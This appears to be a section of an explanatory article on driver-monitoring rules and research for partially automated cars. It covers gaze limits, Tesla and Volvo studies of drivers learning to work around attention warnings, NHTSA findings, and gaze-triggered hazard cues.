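Both rules allow glances away from the road that are long by the standards of crash research. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. At 100 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in two seconds and 97 metres before the EU warning has to start.

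A stricter limit would produce more warnings for drivers who are only checking a junction or reading a sign, and drivers who get many needless warnings tend to start ignoring them. This gives a regulator setting a minimum for every car on sale some reason to be lenient, although drivers can learn the limit.

Under Regulation 171, a look back at the road must last at least 200 milliseconds to count. If a system used only that minimum and the five-second limit, a driver could repeatedly look at a phone for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds without ever getting a warning, even though their eyes would be off the road 96% of the time. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to address repeated short looks away but lets them choose the method, such as requiring a longer look back.

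### Learning the timing of the warnings

The best evidence of how drivers adapt comes from a study of Tesla's Autopilot, which at the time judged attention only by small turning forces on the steering wheel, not by gaze. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Tesla Model 3 each for a month. The study was a joint project of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

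Autopilot's first warning was purely visual, with a message, a small icon of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did nothing for up to about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car beeped, first once and then twice. Finally the tone became continuous, the car slowed down and the driver lost access to automated steering for the rest of the trip.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and got 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the first stage. These are the estimated rates for the first and last weeks:

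| Warnings per 1,000 miles | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

Drivers evidently learned to respond before the warnings became unpleasant. But between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time they had both hands off the wheel around first-stage warnings rose by 33 percentage points, and looks away from the road and activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a warning ended.

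The 26% increase probably understates the change. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the warnings, so most warnings were false alerts from a sensor that could not detect a resting hand. By the fourth week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 43% of the warnings. Based on these percentages and the rates above, warnings that started with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles.

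It is less clear that drivers responded faster to warnings. First-stage warnings became about half a second shorter after the first week, which Mueller and colleagues interpret as faster responses. But when drivers had both hands off the wheel, they took 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the last. They may have got better at ending the warning, which they could also do by turning a dial on the steering wheel. In 3% of cases, they nudged the wheel with a knee or another body part.

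The warning also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage warning, but only 56% of the time while it was showing. Their time looking at the central screen rose from 12% to 32%. Warnings lasted three seconds on average, so each one added only about 0.6 seconds of looking at the screen, and drivers looked back at the road afterwards. Still, an attention warning should appear where drivers can read it without looking away from the road.

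#### How far the findings reach

One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall from nine lockouts in the first week to one in the last reflects the behavior of very few people. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch the system back on, and two of them did so within two seconds at least once. Either they had not understood the message or they hoped it was wrong.

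The analysis of behaviour covers only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one, so it can't show how attentive drivers were during the rest of the trip. The drivers were all getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. About a third of the first-stage warnings had no usable record of where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

A second study found a similar drift with a Volvo system that required hands on the wheel. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people for four weeks each. Two groups were more likely to be distracted or to drive without hands in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was distracted throughout the month, for more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation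 systems* (2024). That group had an updated version of the attention reminders, but its high rate of distraction doesn't necessarily mean the update failed, because the researchers had also started to recruit only frequent highway drivers, who may have differed from the other groups from the start.

Neither study tested gaze-triggered warnings, because neither system used a camera to judge attention. A camera would detect drivers who nudge the wheel while reading a phone. Drivers could probably learn the timing of a camera system too, but they would at least have to look up to avoid a warning.

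### What US regulators and raters found

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Tesla's Autopilot after a series of crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings through a software update. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak given how freely people could use the system. In more than half of the frontal crashes with enough data to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. The agency then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, partly because crashes had continued in updated cars.

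Those findings are strong evidence that drivers were not watching. They can't show how many crashes a camera would have prevented, because they leave out inattentive driving that didn't end in a crash.

IIHS began rating the safeguards in March 2024. It looks for systems that monitor both the driver's eyes and hands, quickly add sound or vibration to their warnings, and slow the car and lock the driver out of the automation if the driver doesn't respond. Of the first 14 systems, it rated 11 poor, two marginal, one (in a Lexus) acceptable and none good. IIHS compares each design with a list of features that research supports, so a high rating suggests that a system is safer but doesn't show that it reduces crashes.

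### Eyes on the obstacle, and still a crash

Better monitoring would solve the problem if drivers who watch the road also act when they have to. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether they do, with 106 Volvo employees on a test track. Each followed another car for 30 minutes at about 70 km/h, in a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Then the car ahead swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane. The driver had about three seconds to react.

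In the first of three experiments, 30 people had no attention warnings, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds straight at least once. The longest such look lasted 39.6 seconds, and one person was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other two experiments added warnings, and the car no longer braked. In the second experiment, a person in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a warning when a single look away reached 3.4 seconds, which is slightly stricter than the EU rule now requires. Nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, and the median share of looks longer than two seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%. These drivers also had clearer instructions than the first group, so the warnings may not explain all of the improvement.

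Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers in these two experiments crashed (28%). Sixty of the 76 had been taught in a half-hour lesson that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Sixteen of those 60 crashed. Half of the 60 also got warnings to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of them crashed, compared with seven of the other half. With groups this small, the hands-on warnings could have cut the crash rate by up to about 16 percentage points or raised it by up to 29.

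Many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. One had been about to steer around the bag but thought the car would do it. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others. But they gave these ratings after the event, and drivers who had just failed to brake had a reason to say they trusted the car.

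#### How much gaze still mattered

Looking away remained a risk even among drivers with warnings. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who didn't crash. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = .008 by Fisher's exact test). The phrase "incorrect prediction despite eyes on threat" in the paper's title therefore fits some crashes better than others.

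The other ten, and all five who crashed in the second experiment, kept their eyes on the road ahead for the whole five seconds, so a camera would have classed these 15 drivers as attentive. They resemble the pilots who looked at the wrong mode label and did nothing, except that the drivers almost certainly recognized the obstacle in their lane but misjudged who would deal with it.

The exact crash rate is unlikely to carry over to real roads. The participants worked for the company that made the car, two test leaders sat in the car with them, and nobody would expect a collision with a balloon to be fatal. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had actively decided not to intervene. No group drove the same route manually, so the experiments don't show how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation. But a few real cases are enough to show that watching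 the road did not guarantee that drivers were ready to act, even if they had been told exactly what the car could not do.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) makes the same objection to the new UN rules, arguing that current eye trackers can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else. The objection is stronger for hands-off driving, where gaze is the main remaining sign of engagement.

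#### Looking for signs of misplaced trust

Gaze may still reveal more than whether the eyes are on the road. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, re-examined recordings of 54 of these drivers to find what distinguished those who later crashed. They found three patterns: little attention to the road ahead, gaze concentrated heavily on the centre of the road, and slow responses to the attention warnings.

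The first two probably describe different drivers, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. One driver is looking at the scenery, and the other is staring straight ahead without checking anything. A simple eyes-on-road rule would wrongly count the second driver as attentive.

An algorithm that combined the three patterns was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. It still needs a test on other drivers, because with only 54 people it is easy to find a combination that fits those particular crashes. Tivesten and colleagues suggest that a car could use the algorithm to decide when to reduce the assistance or switch it off. The third pattern, taking longer and longer to look up after a warning, is especially practical because any car that gives attention warnings can time the responses.

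Another remedy is to make drivers do more. Victor and colleagues recommend either automation that doesn't depend on the driver at all or a system that leaves no doubt that the driver is in charge, for example by sharing the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* offers some support from a survey of 1,260 owners. Owners whose cars stay in assisted mode when they steer were 40% to 48% less likely to report that they would drive hands-free where most people would feel uneasy. The survey relied on self-reports and compared owners of different makes, so the cars' design may not explain the difference.

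### Pointing at the hazard itself

A warning to look at the road leaves the driver to find the danger, while a hazard cue marks it, for example by outlining a cyclist on a head-up display. To do this, the car must recognise the cyclist as well as track the driver's eyes. Hazard cues also raise the awkward design question of why a car that detects a hazard reliably enough to mark it doesn't brake.

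When a car detects a hazard, it should often brake by itself rather than cue the driver. A cue makes more sense when the danger is only possible, such as a child standing near the kerb, or when the sensors are too uncertain to justify hard braking. Braking needlessly on a motorway can cause a crash, whereas an unnecessary cue only draws a glance from the driver.

Simulator studies suggest that such cues can help. In *Directing driver attention with augmented reality cues* (2013), Rusch, Schall and colleagues had 27 middle-aged drivers travel 54 simulated miles of rural road while the display marked possible hazards at the roadside. The marks helped drivers detect more pedestrians and warning signs, but not more vehicles. Drivers also responded slightly faster to marked hazards, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The marks did not make them worse at noticing other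 objects, which is reassuring because headset cues in the military experiments made uncued threats harder to notice.

Those marks appeared regardless of where the driver was looking. In *Gaze guidance reduces the number of collisions with pedestrians in a driving simulator* (2012), Pomarjanschi, Dorr and Barth also used the driver's gaze. Their software briefly marked pedestrians who were about to step into danger and removed the mark as the driver's eyes moved toward it. Drivers with the cues hit fewer pedestrians. The main comparison was with driving without cues, so the study doesn't show whether marks displayed regardless of gaze would have worked as well.

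In the 2000s, Luke Fletcher and Alexander Zelinsky tried the idea in a real car, a research vehicle they built in Australia. It compared the driver's gaze with the road signs its cameras detected, and gave a warning if the driver was speeding and had apparently not looked at the speed sign. Speed signs suit this approach well because they still apply after the car has passed them, so the driver can still act on a warning several seconds later.

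#### Why a gaze trigger is harder to use in traffic

Most hazards leave much less time. Drivers on the Volvo test track had about three seconds after the car ahead swerved, and the delay that Jei and colleagues allowed their drone commanders would have used up all of it. A car's software therefore has to determine almost immediately whether the driver has seen a hazard, so it can withhold a cue only from drivers who are already looking at the hazard.

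The software would also have to trust that look, although in Delft gaze did not predict which road users drivers later recognised.

A gaze-triggered hazard cue would have done little to help most of the drivers who crashed on the test track, because the car didn't detect the obstacle. Even with perfect detection, the cue would have stayed off for drivers who were already looking at the obstacle. They needed to know that the car was not going to brake, so the right signal is an instruction to take control, wherever the driver is looking.

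#### What production cars do

Production cars have long had parts of such a system. From 2006, some Lexus models had a camera that detected when the driver's face was turned away, and they gave an earlier collision warning if there was also an obstacle ahead. The warning did not show where the obstacle was. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have sold night-vision systems that shine a beam at a pedestrian detected in the dark, whether or not the driver has already seen that person.

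No carmaker appears to sell a car that checks whether the driver has looked at a particular hazard and marks it only if they haven't. Driver-facing cameras and software that recognises pedestrians are both now common, but cars still lack a reliable way to match the driver's gaze to a detected hazard fast enough to leave the driver time to respond.
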